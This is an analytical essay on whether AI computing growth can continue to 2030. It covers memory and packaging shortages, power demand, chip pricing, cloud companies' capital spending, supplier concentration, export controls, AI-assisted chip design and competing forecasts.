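Packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, which also does this work, expanded its capacity during 2025 and the shortage eased, but then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ran short. Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. They could get more silicon by outbidding phone makers, but could get little more HBM that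 way because they were already buying nearly all of it.

More money can relieve this kind of shortage within a year or two, because suppliers already know how to make the product. Improving the memory is harder. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* argues that taller and faster stacks now depend more on how well manufacturers can thin and bond the memory chips than on shrinking the memory cells.

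### Electric power

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Slower gains in chip efficiency would make that demand grow faster. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, the electricity needed to run new ones grows 1.8-fold a year. If efficiency improves by only 18% a year, the rate TSMC expects from its transistors, the electricity needed grows 2.1-fold a year.

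Power companies and builders have kept up with demand so far. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a one-gigawatt data centre in about two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts and that companies will be able to supply about 10, so power probably won't stop growth this decade.

The largest sites may already be growing more slowly. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months from August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that level sooner, the record will have doubled about every 11 months from November 2026.

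### Does making more chips make them cheaper?

The H100 gives a rough test of the production explanation, because Nvidia sold the same design for several years. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had spent about $7 billion on H100s and the closely related H200 by mid-2023, and more than $120 billion two years later. The total number sold rose about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. The price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, a drop of about 18% after inflation.

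That is a saving of about 5% per doubling, compared with about 20% for a generation of memory chips in the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison isn't quite fair, since it uses the H100's price rather than its production cost, and Nvidia had little reason to pass on savings while customers were queuing. But it suggests that buyers gained little from longer production runs. They gained far more from a new design, the GB300, which offers more than twice as much computing per dollar as the H100.

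### Who is paying?

The four largest cloud companies spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025. For 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, or 80% more than in 2025. Some of this money pays for higher prices rather than more computing. According to DT Next's *Booming Capex*, Microsoft said in April that expensive components would add $25 billion to its bill for the year.

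Cash from the companies' existing businesses can't keep up with their capital spending. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and early 2026, cash from operations at these four companies and Oracle grew by 23% a year while capital spending grew by 70%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning that they invested more than their operations brought in, but Microsoft didn't.

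Alphabet's cash shortfall grew to $9.1 billion, from $5.9 billion in the previous quarter, when it had its first shortfall in 22 years as a public company. It still plans to spend significantly more in 2027, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. According to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative*, Alphabet is perhaps better placed than any rival to keep spending, so investors' doubts about it are a bad sign for the others.

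These companies are still profitable and can borrow, so negative cash flow doesn't force them to stop spending. But their spending can't outgrow their income by nearly 50 percentage points a year for long unless AI brings in much more revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed contracts for almost $1.7 trillion of future work, which would help. Much of the growth in those contracts comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the revenue depends on whether two young companies can pay.

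### If spending levelled off

Growth in total computing power would slow at once, because it depends directly on spending. The table shows how much the computing power bought each year would grow, assuming that chips take a constant share of the budget:

| Growth in spending | Computing per dollar grows 49% a year | Computing per dollar grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
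| 23% a year, in line with income | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| None | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

In every case, even the last row, companies would still buy more computing power each year than the year before.

Improvement in the chips themselves would slow only if research effort levelled off too, and even then the slowdown would be gradual. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research in the quarter to April 2026, 58% more than a year earlier, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. Revenue grew faster, by 85%, so research spending fell from 9% of revenue to 8%.

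The frozen-effort calculation that Bloom and colleagues' figures made possible for Moore's law also works here. It depends on β, which measures how quickly progress becomes harder. For transistor counts, β was about 0.19. Nvidia's recent budgets suggest a much higher figure. After allowing for rising pay, its research effort grew by roughly 50% in a year, about as fast as computing per dollar, which would put β at about 1. With growth starting at 49% a year, the two values give:

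| Years after effort stops growing | Growth if β = 0.19 | Total gain | Growth if β = 1 | Total gain | Total gain if effort keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 5.4-fold | 14% | 3-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 10 | 25% | 19-fold | 8% | 5-fold | 54-fold |

The higher value is probably too pessimistic, because Nvidia also spends its research money on networking, software and AI models, and people hired in 2026 can't yet have improved any chip on sale. But neither value allows for physical limits, or for the end of one-off gains such as those from using numbers with fewer bits.

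If β is 0.19, Nvidia could sustain the necessary research effort for a long time even if its revenue stayed constant. Its research budget would have to rise by about 12% a year, including pay rises, which would take it from 8% of revenue to about 24% in ten years. Nvidia could afford that, since it kept 56% of its revenue as profit in the quarter to October 2026. If β is 1, the budget would have to rise by more than 50% a year, and with constant revenue it would exceed Nvidia's entire revenue in about six years.

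### A few suppliers

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. TSMC makes and packages most advanced AI chips, three companies make HBM, and Nvidia designs most of the chips sold. Sequencing had a similar problem with market concentration after 2011, when Illumina dominated and prices stopped falling quickly.

Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs in the quarter to October 2026, even more than Illumina's 68%. If Nvidia sold everything at cost, buyers would get about four times as much for their money, equivalent to three and a half years of progress at 49% a year. Competition could therefore keep prices falling for a while even if chips stopped improving, but it can eliminate that margin only once.

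But unlike genetics laboratories, which can't build their own sequencers, Nvidia's largest customers can design their own chips. Google and Amazon use their own chips, and Google has begun selling its TPUs to others. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nvidia also didn't slow down once it was dominant. Its Rubin chips brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of shipments.

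The comparison with DNA sequencing is also too reassuring about supply. If Illumina had failed, laboratories could have kept using their machines for a time, and other companies already had workable methods. A new AI chip needs ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and a supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so trouble at any one of them holds up the rest. Customers can design a rival to Nvidia's chip, but they still need TSMC to make it.

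### Export controls

Government policy has already changed how much computing some buyers can get. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. In Epoch AI's data, the H20 gave about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025 but $0.2 billion in the third, after the United States tightened the limits.

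The United States has also restricted HBM. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new controls ended those sales, and American chip designers then bought nearly all of the supply. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including what China makes itself. Some restricted chips still get past the controls. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

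China's chip industry is now a better test of whether progress is inevitable than the Soviet one was, because it has customers, money and competing companies, but export controls keep it from buying the best foreign machines. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, even though China had strong reasons to build something larger. This fits the view that a trend depends on a network of suppliers. But the controls are only a few years old, and China may still build its own network.

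### Can AI supply the effort?

If AI systems can design chips, research effort could keep growing after companies stop hiring human researchers, and the frozen-effort calculation would no longer apply.

The longest dispute about this concerns floorplanning, deciding where a chip's large blocks go. In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that an AI system could do it in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that older optimisation software and a commercial tool often did better. Google replied that the group had given the system far less computing power and hadn't first trained it on other chips, which was central to the method.

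Google has used the system for several generations of TPU, so the company presumably finds it useful. That doesn't show it beats the best commercial software, and outsiders can't check because the TPU designs are secret. The benefit is also modest, since by 2024 Google said the system's layouts needed about 6% less wiring than its engineers' layouts.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that uses language models to improve programs, had mixed results as well. It found some unnecessary bits in one of the TPU's arithmetic circuits, but Google's ordinary design software also caught them. It made an important part of the training software for Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so they can probably improve on these results.

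Even if AI could design chips perfectly, companies would still need time to build factories. Suppose a new node takes six years, half for research and half for building factories and increasing output. If AI did the research ten times as fast, the node would take 3.3 years. If the research took no time, the node would still take three years, so progress could at most double in speed. Engineers also have to test many of their ideas on real wafers, which take months to make.

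AI could make a bigger difference in work that doesn't require a new factory, such as writing better software or designing chips that use an existing node more efficiently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It predicts that physical expansion will meet limits within about a decade, but that algorithms could improve much faster once AI does the research.

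### Forecasts to 2030

Most of the optimistic forecasts are about total computing power, not better chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that by 2030 companies could train a model with 100,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At current growth rates, it projects a 10,000-fold increase, which is well below that limit but assumes growth of only 3.7-fold a year for seven years. Epoch AI measures fivefold annual growth, which would produce a 78,000-fold increase over the same period, much closer to the limit. Epoch AI nevertheless expects current trends to continue through 2030.

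Other researchers expect a slowdown because larger expansions take longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an Epoch AI essay that makes this argument. A company that wants ten times as much computing power may need new data centres, which take two years to build, and new chip factories, which take three to five. It has to commit the money before it knows whether its last expansion has paid off, so investors may prefer smaller expansions.

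The data so far fit either view. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether investment will keep rising. The safety report's forecast holds only "if investment is sustained", and investment has to keep rising for growth to continue at its current rate. But Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows Wall Street analysts' average forecast for capital spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts have raised their estimates every few months, so this forecast may be too low. If it is right,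 growth in the computing power bought each year will slow to about 1.5-fold a year starting in 2028, even if chips keep improving at 49% a year.

The largest training runs could grow faster than that for a while, because a company can give one run a larger share of its chips. The cost of these runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2026, at that rate the largest in 2030 would cost $150 billion, about an eighth of the capital spending that analysts expect from all the largest cloud companies that year. The largest in 2032 would cost $1.8 trillion, more than all the spending expected in 2030.
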